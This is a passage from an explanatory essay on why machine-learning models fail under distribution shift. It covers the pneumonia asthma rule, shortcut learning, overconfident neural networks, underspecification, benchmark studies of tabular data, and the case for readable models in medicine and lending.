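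A random split puts patients from the same hospitals, treated in the same way, into both the training and the test data. With thousands of cases in each, the asthma rule almost certainly held in the test data too, although none of the project's papers gives test results for asthma patients separately.

Even a strict safety standard would have missed the danger of sending patients home, because the rules were tested on patients treated in hospital. The project's doctors wanted at least 99% of the patients labelled low risk to survive. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) produced rule sets that met this standard by making a missed death count for much more than an unnecessary admission. One rule set labelled 1,521 test patients low risk, and 15 of them (about 1%) died. But all 1,521 had received hospital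 care, so the test did not show how often such patients would die without it, which a doctor needs to know when deciding whether to send them home.

In symbols, the model estimated

$$P(\text{death} \mid X, \text{usual care})$$

while the decision depends on

$$P(\text{death} \mid X, \text{treatment at home})$$

Cooper and colleagues knew about this gap in 1997. They explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. The ideal data would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital, but they considered such a trial unethical because some severely ill people would be assigned to home.

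To see what happens when the assumption fails, suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with the usual intensive care and that 20% would die at home. A model that predicts a 5% risk is correct for patients who receive the usual care. But if doctors rely on it to send 1,000 of these patients home, 200 will die instead of 50. Using the model has changed $P(Y \mid X)$ even though the patients are the same, so its use has caused a concept shift. New data collected before deployment would still show a 5% death rate. The higher rate would appear only in data collected after deployment, once patients had died.

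Having some patients treated at home in the second dataset helped, but it did not fully solve the problem. The best neural network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, and five of them (1.3%) had a dire outcome. Doctors had sent 280 patients home, and five of those (1.8%) had a dire outcome. These rates do not establish that the network could send more people home at no greater risk, because the published counts imply that 132 of its 394 patients had been treated in hospital, including three of the five who had dire outcomes. Nobody knows how those 132 would have done at home. The first caveat Cooper and colleagues give for their cost estimate is that it assumes these patients would have done equally well there.

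The assumption may hold for most patients. Cooper and colleagues cite a controlled trial of 1,743 pneumonia patients in which doctors who could see a mortality model's predictions used fewer hospital resources without harming patients' well-being. The danger is greatest for groups whose good results depend on treatment that the model might lead doctors to withhold. Such a group can be too small to affect a trial's average.

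The asthma rule could be useful for other purposes. The company that compiled the first dataset wanted to compare hospitals' death rates after adjusting for how ill their patients were. For that comparison, it helps to know that asthma patients who receive the usual care tend to survive.

### How the resignation model differs

Varshney and Alemzadeh's model of resignations at IBM learned a rule that would have failed for a different reason. Contracts tied employees from acquired companies to IBM, so the model learned that they were unlikely to resign. It would still have predicted this after the contracts expired and they were free to leave. IBM wanted to use the predictions to offer raises to people at risk of leaving, so it might have overlooked this group just when raises were most needed to keep them.

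The contract did keep people at the company, so the rule described a real cause and was not spurious in that sense. A designer who allowed only causal features might well have kept it. The rule was unsafe because the cause it relied on was about to disappear.

Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that the company also needs to know whether a raise would cause an employee to stay. A model may correctly predict that someone will resign to care for a parent, but a raise might not change that person's mind. As with pneumonia, predicting what will happen under current practice doesn't establish what a different action would achieve.

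The two rules, and the surname rule from the solar loan project, call for different checks:

| Rule | Does it hold for new cases? | How it does harm | Would fresh data expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired employees stay | Until the contracts expire | The company overlooks people about to leave | Yes, if collected after the expiry |
| Asthma lowers the risk of death | As long as asthma patients get the same care | Doctors withhold the care that made it true | Only after doctors have acted on it |
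| Surname predicts repayment | Probably | Decisions become unfair to a religion or caste | No, because it keeps predicting well |

Methods for handling distribution shift target rules like the one about contracts and offer little protection against the surname rule. The asthma rule falls in between, because whether it is true depends on what people do with it. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) illustrated the general point with an imagined model trained on a million patients that reaches an AUC of 0.95 on test data. He considered it unsafe to use on real patients until a human expert had understood and edited it.

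### When the best predictor follows a shortcut

Rules that fail under shift often rest on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data through an association that may not last. A small example shows why an algorithm that maximises accuracy will choose one. Suppose that an outcome is equally likely to be yes or no, and that two yes-or-no features predict it. The stable feature agrees with the outcome 75% of the time everywhere. The shortcut agrees with it 90% of the time in the training data. Given the outcome, the two features are independent of each other. There are then four kinds of training case:

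| | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable feature right** | 67.5% | 7.5% |
| **Stable feature wrong** | 22.5% | 2.5% |

When the two features agree, they are right in 67.5 of every 70 cases, or about 96%. When they disagree, the shortcut is right in 22.5 of every 30 cases, or 75%. The most accurate predictor therefore always follows the shortcut and is right 90% of the time. The stable feature affects how confident the predictor should be, but not its answer.

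Suppose the shortcut agrees with the label at rate $q$ in deployment. A predictor that relies on the shortcut then has accuracy $q$, while one that uses only the stable feature stays at 75%. The shortcut remains the better choice until $q$ falls below 75%, so a shift from 90% to 80% would not justify giving it up. If $q$ falls to 10%, so does the accuracy, which is far worse than guessing.

The model's confidence also becomes misleading. At $q = 10\%$, the two features agree in 30% of cases and are right in only a quarter of those, but the model's confidence there is still 96%. A system that refers uncertain cases to a person would decide these cases itself and refer the others, where the model's confidence is 75%.

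Excluding the shortcut lowers accuracy by 15 points if nothing changes and raises it by 65 points if $q$ falls to 10%. If those were the only two possibilities, exclusion would raise expected accuracy once the chance of that fall exceeded 18.75%. Neither the training data nor a test set from the same source contains any information about that chance.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with real images. They added a faint watermark to 80% of dog photographs and 20% of cat photographs, then trained neural networks to tell the animals apart. On new images with the same watermark pattern, these networks had an AUC of 0.92. Their AUC fell to 0.79 when the watermark appeared on half of each animal's pictures, making it uninformative. Networks trained on images balanced in this way scored about 0.89 on both test sets. Learning the shortcut had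 raised the first group's AUC by about 4 points under the original conditions and lowered it by about 10 when the association disappeared.

A network can combine a shortcut with better evidence. A network that used only the watermark would have had an AUC of 0.5 on the balanced images, so these networks must also have learned something about the animals. Their AUC was higher on images without watermarks (0.86) than on the balanced images, where a watermark on a cat could mislead them.

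### Why training can favour shortcuts even when they add nothing

In the numerical example, the model learns the shortcut because it is more accurate. Networks may also rely on a shortcut when another feature predicts the outcome just as well. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with images made of two halves. One half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the other showed a car or a truck. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so a network could have learned to use either half.

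The networks relied almost entirely on the digits. When Shah and colleagues shuffled the digits among the test images, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing, while shuffling the vehicles barely changed it. This tendency to learn the simpler pattern and largely ignore the more complex one is known as simplicity bias. Averaging several networks did not reliably solve the problem, because they tended to rely on the same simple feature. The test was deliberately extreme, pairing a very easy feature with a much harder one. Clark and colleagues' networks learned about both the watermark and the animals, which suggests that the neglect is often only partial.

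Simplicity bias, a model's preference for simple patterns, is often useful because it discourages the model from memorising noise. It is dangerous only if the simple feature is unreliable, but unreliable features such as hospital labels, watermarks and backgrounds are often easier to detect than a disease or an animal's shape.

Margins can have a similar effect. The margin of a linear model is the distance between its decision boundary and the nearest training case. Common training procedures tend towards wide margins, which usually help on new data of the same kind. Suppose that the stable feature is always $+1$ or $-1$, matching the outcome, and that the shortcut is always $+3$ or $-3$ and also matches it throughout the training data. A model with weight $a$ on the stable feature and $b$ on the shortcut has the margin

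$$\frac{a + 3b}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}}$$

Using only the stable feature gives a margin of 1. The widest possible margin, about 3.2, requires $b = 3a$, which gives the shortcut three times the weight merely because its values are larger. If the shortcut later reverses, a case that should have a positive score gets $a - 3b = -8a$. The model then misclassifies every case, although the stable feature alone would have classified them all correctly.

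In this small model, a single training case in which the shortcut pointed the wrong way would fix the problem, because the widest-margin solution would then put no weight on the shortcut. Real networks have many more features, which they can use to fit such exceptions one at a time. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2021) identifies two reasons models use the shortcut even in tasks where the stable features alone predict the outcome perfectly. One is geometric. Fitting a large training set with only the stable features can require larger weights than using the shortcut for most cases and fitting the few exceptions separately. Because a preference for wide margins is a preference for small weights, it can favor the shortcut.

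The other reason is that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains most networks, is slow. A shortcut that is right in most cases gains weight early. Once the model gets nearly all cases right, the remaining errors produce only small corrections. The shortcut's weight can then take an extremely long time to disappear, and training usually stops well before it does.

### How model size affects the choice

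A larger model may still learn the shortcut instead of the complex, stable feature, because it is better at memorising exceptions. A model large enough to fit every one of 1,000 training cases from the numerical example has to memorise 100 exceptions if it follows the shortcut and 250 if it follows the stable feature. A training procedure that favours memorising fewer cases will therefore favour the shortcut.

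Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that as they made image models larger, average error fell but error rose on the group the models classified least accurately. They tested this on two tasks. One was telling waterbirds from landbirds when most waterbirds appeared against water and most landbirds against land. The other was recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people were men. In both tasks, the researchers gave more weight in training to rare combinations, such as waterbirds on land.

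The extra weight stopped helping because a large enough model fits every training case, including the rare ones. Once it does, those cases add nothing to the training loss, whatever weight the designer gives them. Sagawa and colleagues got better results by discarding cases from the common groups until all groups were the same size. This removes the shortcut's advantage, but it throws away data and requires the designer to know beforehand what the shortcut is.

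### A hospital shortcut in chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) give a medical example in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University's hospital network. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed signs of pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from each of the other two. A network could therefore predict pneumonia much better than chance by recognising the hospital, without detecting any sign of disease in the lungs.

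A network trained to identify the hospital an image came from was right for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. Ranking every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image gave an AUC of 0.861, without using any medical information.

A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from two hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. The Indiana estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885) because only about 1% of the 3,807 images showed pneumonia. The drop alone doesn't prove that the network used the hospital an image came from as a shortcut, since the patients and equipment in Indiana may have been different.

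Zech and colleagues therefore varied the shortcut directly, selecting training images so that pneumonia was either equally common at NIH and Mount Sinai or ten times as common at one of them. With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. With a tenfold difference, it did better than the network trained with equal rates on images from the training hospitals, but not on those from Indiana. This makes the hospital shortcut a much more convincing explanation, because the only thing they deliberately changed was how strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis.

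Pooling data from several hospitals is a common way to make a model more general. In this case it created the shortcut, because knowing which hospital an image came from can't help predict pneumonia when all the images come from the same one. Differences between departments could still create smaller shortcuts within a single hospital.

### Do larger pretrained models rely less on shortcuts?

Sagawa and colleagues varied model size but kept the training data fixed. Many current models are first trained on a large general collection of images or text, called pretraining, which can teach them features that a small dataset would not. For example, a model that already recognises birds against many backgrounds can rely less on water in the background to classify them.

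Pretraining data have their own shortcuts, however. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP models, which learn by matching internet images with their captions. These models had looked unusually robust, but mostly on tests designed around the weaknesses of networks trained on ImageNet, an older collection of labelled photographs. Wang and colleagues instead grouped photographs of animals by background and chose the pairs of backgrounds between which a CLIP model's accuracy dropped most. Accuracy also dropped for CLIP models of various designs, but much less for ImageNet networks. Because the backgrounds were chosen for their effect on CLIP, this comparison was bound to favour ImageNet networks, as the older tests had favoured CLIP. The drop was smaller for larger CLIP models and for those trained on better data.

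Newer models that answer questions about images had a similar weakness in 2025. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected errors that OpenAI's GPT-4o made on existing tests and kept those they could trace to a misleading association. They identified 124 types and wrote further questions with synthetic images for each. The best of 15 models answered 37.1% of the questions correctly. This result shows that very broad pretraining had not removed the problem. It is weak evidence of how often shortcuts mislead these models in ordinary use, because the questions came from known failures and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

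Additional training on some of the synthetic examples raised accuracy to 78.4%, even on types of association not included in that training. Models can therefore learn to resist shortcuts more generally, at least within this kind of test. But further training on narrow data can also teach language models broadly harmful behaviour.

Results on model size conflict less than they seem to, because the models were trained on different data. Sagawa and colleagues enlarged models that learned the task only from a small, skewed dataset, and the extra capacity went into memorising exceptions. Larger CLIP models had vast and varied data in which many shortcuts fail often enough to be worth abandoning. When a hospital adapts a large pretrained model to a few thousand of its own records, the model may start with better features, but the hospital's records still determine which of them look useful. If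 those records contain no treatment variable and few deaths among asthma patients, neither size nor pretraining gives the model a basis for predicting anything but a low risk for these patients.

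## Why boosted trees and deep networks are hard to predict under shift

People could explain the faults in the pneumonia and chest X-ray models once they had found them. Premise 3 is about predicting faults before anyone finds them. Varshney and Alemzadeh argue that boosted trees and deep networks are so complex that it is very hard to anticipate how they will react to a shift in the data, or whether harm will follow.

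### Accuracy, foresight and harm

The premise combines a claim about how well people can predict a model's behavior under shift with a claim about harm. Neither is the same as the claim that complex models become less accurate under shift, and any of the three can be true without the others.

A loss of accuracy can be foreseeable. For example, a model that errs more often on older patients will do worse at a hospital with more of them. But a model's errors can also move unexpectedly to a different group of patients while its overall accuracy stays the same.

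Whether a prediction causes harm depends partly on how people use it. The asthma rule's predictions were easy to foresee, but the danger lay in what doctors might do with them, which can't be determined by inspecting the model.

Anyone who has a model, however complex, can run it on a particular case and see the output. It is harder to say how the model will behave on all the cases it might be given, including those nobody has thought to try.

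### How gradient boosting works

A decision tree sorts cases by yes-or-no tests, such as whether a patient is over 65, and gives the same prediction to every case that ends up in the same group. A single small tree is crude. Gradient boosting, the method behind popular programs such as XGBoost and LightGBM, adds up hundreds of them:

1. Start with the same prediction for every case, usually the average outcome.
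2. Subtract the current predictions from the true outcomes to get the errors.
3. Fit a small tree that predicts these errors from the features.
4. Multiply the tree's output by a learning rate, often about 0.1, and add it to the current predictions.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a chosen number of trees.

With a starting value $F_0$, a learning rate $\eta$ and trees $h_1$ to $h_M$, the final model is

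$$F_M(x) = F_0 + \eta \sum_{m=1}^{M} h_m(x)$$

These steps minimise squared error. For other loss functions, step 2 uses the direction in which changing each prediction would reduce the loss fastest (the negative gradient, hence the name).

Suppose the training data are the whole numbers from 0 to 10 with outcomes $y = 2x$. The starting prediction is the average outcome, 10. A tree with one split can do no better than to separate 0–5 from 6–10, where the average errors are −5 and +6. With a learning rate of 1, to keep the arithmetic simple, the predictions become 5 and 16. The next tree separates 0 and 1 from the rest, subtracts 4 from their predictions and adds about 0.9 to the others. After enough rounds, the predictions are close to 0, 2, 4, ..., 20.

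Every split lies between two training values, so $x = 20$ falls on the same side of every split as $x = 10$ and gets the same prediction. That prediction goes from 10 to 16 to 16.9 and ends at about 20. It would also be about 20 for $x = 1{,}000$. A straight line fitted to the same data predicts 40 at $x = 20$ and 2,000 at $x = 1{,}000$.

The training data fit two possibilities equally well: the outcome may keep rising, or it may level off at 20, as the effect of a drug might at high doses. If it keeps rising, the line is right and the trees are 20 too low at $x = 20$. If it levels off, the trees are right and the line is 20 too high.

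Boosted trees are therefore quite predictable when a single feature takes an extreme value, because the output stops changing. Their output is harder to predict for unfamiliar combinations of ordinary values. A model that splits each of 20 features at 10 points divides the possible cases into as many as $11^{20}$ cells, or about $7 \times 10^{20}$. Almost all of these cells contain no training cases, and the prediction in an empty cell is a sum of numbers fitted to training cases in other cells.

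This opacity comes from trees that combine several features, not from boosting itself. If every tree has only one split, the model is a sum of step-shaped curves, one per feature, and a person can plot them all.

### Why ReLU networks can become certain far from the data

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such a network almost always becomes arbitrarily confident if its input moves far enough in a fixed direction. The proof has four steps:

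1. Each unit is either switched off or linear. The units together divide the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the whole network is a linear formula.
2. The regions are convex, so a straight path can't leave one and come back to it. Since there are finitely many, a path outward from the origin must eventually enter a region and stay there for good.
3. In that last region, the score of each class changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have identical weights there, the highest score pulls ahead of the others by an amount that keeps growing.
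4. The network converts scores to probabilities by taking exponentials, so the probability of the leading class approaches 1.

With two classes, if the lead grows by $c$ for each unit of distance $t$, the confidence far out is roughly

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-ct}}$$

For $c = 0.5$ this gives a confidence of 73% at a distance of 2, 99.3% at 10 and more than 99.99% at 20, whether or not the prediction is correct. A rule that refers low-confidence cases to a person will not catch the cases at the larger distances, because the network's confidence there is close to 100%.

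The proof also covers logistic regression, which is the special case with a single region, so the confidence of logistic regression also approaches 100% far from its training data. The confidence of boosted trees levels off instead, because their output stops changing, but it may level off at a high value.

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, and image pixels can't. Hein and colleagues tested how much this matters by multiplying the pixel values of random-noise images until a network was 99.9% confident about them. The typical multiple ranged from 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits to 28 for one trained on photographs of house numbers. Most of the resulting images had pixel values outside the valid range, but when the researchers forced the values back into it, the ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident about nearly all of the images.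 The theorem's assumption is less artificial for tabular data, where a clerk who enters a patient's weight in grams instead of kilograms multiplies that feature by 1,000.

### Why outputs often drift towards a constant instead

Less extreme inputs often have the opposite effect. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets of images and text, then tested them on shifted versions, such as noisy images or sketches in place of photographs. The more the new data differed from the training data, the closer the predictions came to a constant, which was roughly the best prediction a network could make if it ignored its input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, this constant is a probability of 10% for each class.

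The weights in a deep network's later layers respond to a narrow set of patterns found in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs match these patterns less well, so the signal shrinks as it passes from layer to layer. This leaves the effect of the biases, which are fixed numbers that each layer adds regardless of the input. Kang and colleagues measured the shrinking signal in networks trained on two image datasets and found that the fixed numbers alone produced almost exactly the best constant prediction.

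The two findings are compatible. Multiplying an input makes every signal in the network larger, while a sketch of a dog is about as bright as a photograph but contains fewer of the patterns that the weights respond to. Hein and colleagues' measurements include both effects. One of their networks recognised ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Its average confidence was 95% on new images of these and 80% on images of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. The drop is a move towards the constant, but 80% is still much too high when every possible answer is wrong. Hein and colleagues also raised the same network's confidence to 100% by slightly adjusting noise images.

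Kang and colleagues report exceptions, such as deliberately distorted inputs, and they can't yet predict when the drift will occur or how far it will go. Their finding describes a useful general tendency, but a hospital couldn't rely on it for a particular patient.

Drift toward a constant prediction could do harm even if it were reliable. If 1% of the training patients had a certain disease, a network that drifts all the way to the constant will predict a risk of about 1% for an unfamiliar patient, which a doctor could easily take as reassurance. The designer has some control over this constant, though. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten classes, the best constant prediction is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$ for any answer and 0 for declining. As the images became less familiar,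 these networks declined more often, while standard classifiers never did.

Designers can also train networks to reduce false confidence or change their structure. Hein and colleagues trained networks to be unsure about noise images, including the nearby variants that drew the highest confidence they could find. For the network that recognised animals and vehicles, confidence on this adversarial noise fell from 100% to 11%, with no increase in test error. However, its confidence on photographs of other objects stayed at 76%, so the training helped least on the unfamiliar images that most resembled familiar ones. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network and proves that confidence in the original classes then cannot approach certainty far from the data.

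### Models with equal test scores that behave differently

Behavior under shift is also hard to predict because the same training procedure can produce many different models. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. If these models differ on other data, the designer can't tell from the standard held-out test how the trained model will behave on that data.

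Underspecification is a different problem from the hospital and watermark shortcuts, which models learned because they improved accuracy. When a training procedure is underspecified, the model that does better under shift is only as accurate on the training distribution as the alternatives, so chance factors such as the random starting weights determine which model training produces.

The problem also occurs in models simple enough for anyone to read. D'Amour and colleagues demonstrate it with a standard epidemic model that has two unknown numbers: $\beta$, the rate at which an infected person infects others while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and $D$, the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, cases grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and the early data determine only that difference. For example, $\beta = 0.6$ with $D = 2.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$ with $D = 20$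 both give a rate of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. By the usual formula, however, 6% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and 48% in the second.

For deep networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed. They also compared 30 copies of a larger network that had started from the same pretraining on a much bigger collection. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

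| Test images | ResNet-50 | Larger pretrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Strong change of contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Strong change of brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings and positions | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 differed more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary photographs, and their results on ordinary photographs gave little indication of which would do best on pixelated ones. But these differences are small next to the average drop of 56 points, so testing a single copy on pixelated images would have shown that all of them would do badly.

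Individual outputs were harder to predict than overall accuracy. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 51% of the images of objects in unusual settings, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because models that are usually wrong can give many different wrong answers.

The medical results are similar but less certain. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease had similar scores on images from camera types in the training data, but their scores varied more on a camera type that was missing from it. Only 287 images came from that camera type, although a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not explain the variation.

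In an experiment more relevant to harm, D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The versions were almost equally accurate, at 96.0% to 96.5%. But the correlation between a model's gender associations for occupations and the real proportion of women in those occupations varied widely, from 0.26 to 0.51. Accuracy therefore gave almost no information about how much a model relied on stereotypes. A test designed to measure that reliance did reveal it, so people can sometimes tell whether a complex model's outputs will be harmful, provided someone thinks of the harm first.

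### When accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on new data

The best evidence that complex models are predictable under shift comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021). They trained more than 3,000 models, mostly on images, and measured each one's accuracy on data like its training data and on shifted data. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the models often fell almost exactly on a straight line. The fit ($R^2$) was 0.996 for new photographs collected in the same way as the originals, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years.

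The models did lose accuracy on the shifted data, but by an amount that depended closely on where they started. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data moved it along the line, not away from it. Logistic regression, nearest-neighbour methods and other older techniques fell on the same line as deep networks. On these shifts, then, simple models had no special robustness. They were less accurate to begin with and less accurate afterwards. (They were not readable in a useful sense either, since a weight on a single pixel means little to a person.)

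The line is more useful for choosing between models than for deciding whether one is safe. To draw it, a designer must test at least two models against outcomes from the new domain, and a hospital that has those outcomes could test its own model directly. Without them, the hospital can guess that the more accurate model will remain so, but can't tell whether it will be accurate enough.

The most striking exception to the pattern is medical. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in images of breast cancer tissue and tested them on tissue from a hospital that was not in the training data. Among models that were 95% accurate on the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the variation, and heavily altering the training images to make them more diverse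 only reduced it. Premise 3 describes this case well. The road accident models of Liu and colleagues were similarly unpredictable between California and Oregon.

### Do the benchmarks test the wrong shifts?

Salaudeen and colleagues objected in 2025 that benchmarks on which accuracy follows a line are misspecified as tests of robustness. The earlier numerical example of a shortcut makes the objection easier to see. The stable feature was right 75% of the time everywhere, and the shortcut was right 90% of the time in training. Consider three models that rely on the shortcut to different degrees, and follow the stable feature in the remaining cases:

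| How often the model follows the shortcut | Accuracy in training domain | New domain, shortcut right 80% of the time | New domain, shortcut right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| In half of all cases, at random | 82.5% | 77.5% | 42.5% |
| Always | 90% | 80% | 10% |

In the milder shift, the three models lie on a rising line, and the one that depends entirely on the shortcut is the best in both domains. In the severe shift, the line slopes steeply downwards. A benchmark with only the milder shift would therefore make the shortcut look harmless. A rising line shows that the patterns the models used kept working well enough in the new domain, but not that they would keep working after a reversal.

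Experiments with ColoredMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits whose colour is associated with the correct label, support this reasoning. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods kept high accuracy in domains where the association had the usual direction, but did poorly in one where it was reversed. The gap between the worst result and the typical one stayed wide when another domain with the usual direction was added, but became much smaller when the added domain had the reversed direction. How robust a method appears can therefore depend on which domains are in the benchmark.

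How much the objection matters depends on the shifts a model will encounter. If shortcuts usually weaken a little and rarely reverse, the benchmarks are realistic and their lines are a fair guide. Reversals seem most likely when people act on a model's predictions, as doctors might have done with the asthma rule. No benchmark built from records of existing practice contains such a shift.

### Boosted trees, networks and foundation models on tables

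Most of this evidence concerns images, while lenders and hospitals often work with tables. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. They included three versions of boosted trees, an ordinary neural network, five networks designed for tables and a range of methods intended to withstand shift. For each task, the benchmark reports the shift gap, which is accuracy in the new domain minus accuracy in the training domain. These are some of the gaps for the best boosted trees:

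| Prediction | What differs in the new domain | Shift gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a student's next answer is correct | School | −34.49 |
| Repayment of a home equity loan | Estimated risk level | −22.58 |
| Public health insurance coverage | Disability status | −14.46 |
| Death in intensive care | Type of insurance | −6.30 |
| Sepsis within six hours | Length of stay | −6.05 |
| Diabetes | Race | −4.48 |
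| Income above $56,000 | Region | −1.25 |

The size of the gap varies greatly from one task to another. The gaps can't be used to estimate how often shift hurts performance, because the benchmark includes only tasks on which well-tuned models had a statistically significant gap.

No method consistently did better than boosted trees and the ordinary network. Some methods designed to withstand shift had smaller gaps, but they were also less accurate in the training domain, and a smaller gap is not much use if it comes from doing worse there.

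Nevertheless, a model's accuracy in the training domain, together with the change in how often the outcome occurred, accounted for 99% of the variation in its accuracy in the new domain. This is of limited help in predicting accuracy, because a designer rarely knows the new frequency of the outcome beforehand. Part of the relationship may also be arithmetic. If 90% of people repay in one place and 70% in another, a model that always predicts repayment loses 20 percentage points of accuracy without behaving any differently. Methods designed for label shift did not solve the problem.

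None of the 19 methods was a linear model or a short list of rules, the models that matter most for inherently safe design. The benchmark is good evidence that switching from boosted trees to a neural network won't prevent losses under shift, but it can't be used to tell whether readable models lose less.

Tabular foundation models are a newer family in which a developer trains one large network on many prediction tasks drawn from real or artificial tables. To use the network, a hospital supplies some of its own records with known outcomes and the features of a new patient. The network then predicts that patient's outcome, and its weights do not change.

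Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, found that a tabular foundation model can generalise after training on a single table. They trained 88 models this way and tested them on 107 other tables. A model trained only on a table about colleges nearly matched a random forest on standard collections of unrelated tasks. They suggest that the network learns a general way to find similar records among the examples it receives and combine their outcomes. In support, they report that more accurate models were better at retrieving points from their examples, and that forcing the network to behave more like a nearest-neighbour method made only a limited difference to its performance.

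These tests on unfamiliar tables did not measure robustness to shift, because the examples and the new cases came from the same table. Under shift, the examples might come from one hospital and the new patients from another. If Shaheen and colleagues are right about retrieval, such a model would probably share some weaknesses of boosted trees. If the examples follow $y = 2x$ for $x$ from 0 to 10, a weighted average of their outcomes can't exceed 20, whatever the new value of $x$. After a concept shift, the most similar records would still have the old outcomes. But a hospital could correct the model without retraining it, by replacing the examples with its own recent records once it had collected their outcomes.

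### Are simple models easier to foresee?

A straight line's predictions are the easiest to foresee, but they are also among the easiest to make extremely wrong. If the outcome in the boosting example levels off at 20, the line is 180 too high at $x = 100$, and the error keeps growing as $x$ increases. Anyone who sees the formula can work this out beforehand and guard against it, for instance by treating every $x$ above 10 as 10, which makes the line's output flat there, like that of the trees. This cap is as much a guess about the world as the line was, but someone has chosen it deliberately.

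Seeing the formula helps less when features are correlated. Suppose two features are always equal in the training data, and the outcome equals both. A linear model can fit this data perfectly with weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 11 and −10. In a new domain where the first feature is 5 and the second is 6, these three versions predict 5, 6 and −5. A reader would probably be suspicious of the last version. Choosing between the first two requires knowing which feature will continue to match the outcome, and the weights contain no information about that.

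D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in linear scores that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Variants often occur together, so researchers usually keep only one from each closely related cluster. The team built 1,000 scores that differed in which variants they kept. The scores' accuracy was about equal for new British participants in a large health study, but varied much more for non-British participants. A score's accuracy rank in one group was only weakly related to its rank in the other (a rank correlation of 0.135). Researchers could inspect every weight but could not tell from the weights which variants actually influence eye pressure.

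Simplicity therefore makes a model's outputs easier to foresee, but not necessarily its errors, which also depend on what is true in the new domain. Very small models still have one advantage, which is that a person can check every possible output. A list of five rules and a default has only six, so before using it at a new hospital, a doctor could ask whether each would still be right for the patients there. With a deep network or a sum of several hundred trees, the doctor could only test the cases that someone had thought of.

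## Models whose decision rule people can read and correct

A doctor can check every output of a five-rule list, but this protects patients only if the doctor recognises a wrong output. Varshney and Alemzadeh's proposed remedy therefore works only if some models are both readable and accurate, and if readers can recognise a bad rule.

### What counts as readable

An interpretable model is one whose actual decision rule a person can read and check. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for such models but offers no all-purpose definition, because what people can read depends on the field. For tabular data, designers usually limit the number of rules or terms, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

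Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, sort these models by how much of them a person can follow. A reader can work through a whole small decision tree by hand. An additive model may be too large for that, but the reader can study one part at a time. A nearest-neighbour method predicts from the most similar past cases, and the reader can understand only that procedure. It has no written rule that someone could edit to remove a fault, so it is of little use for inherently safe design.

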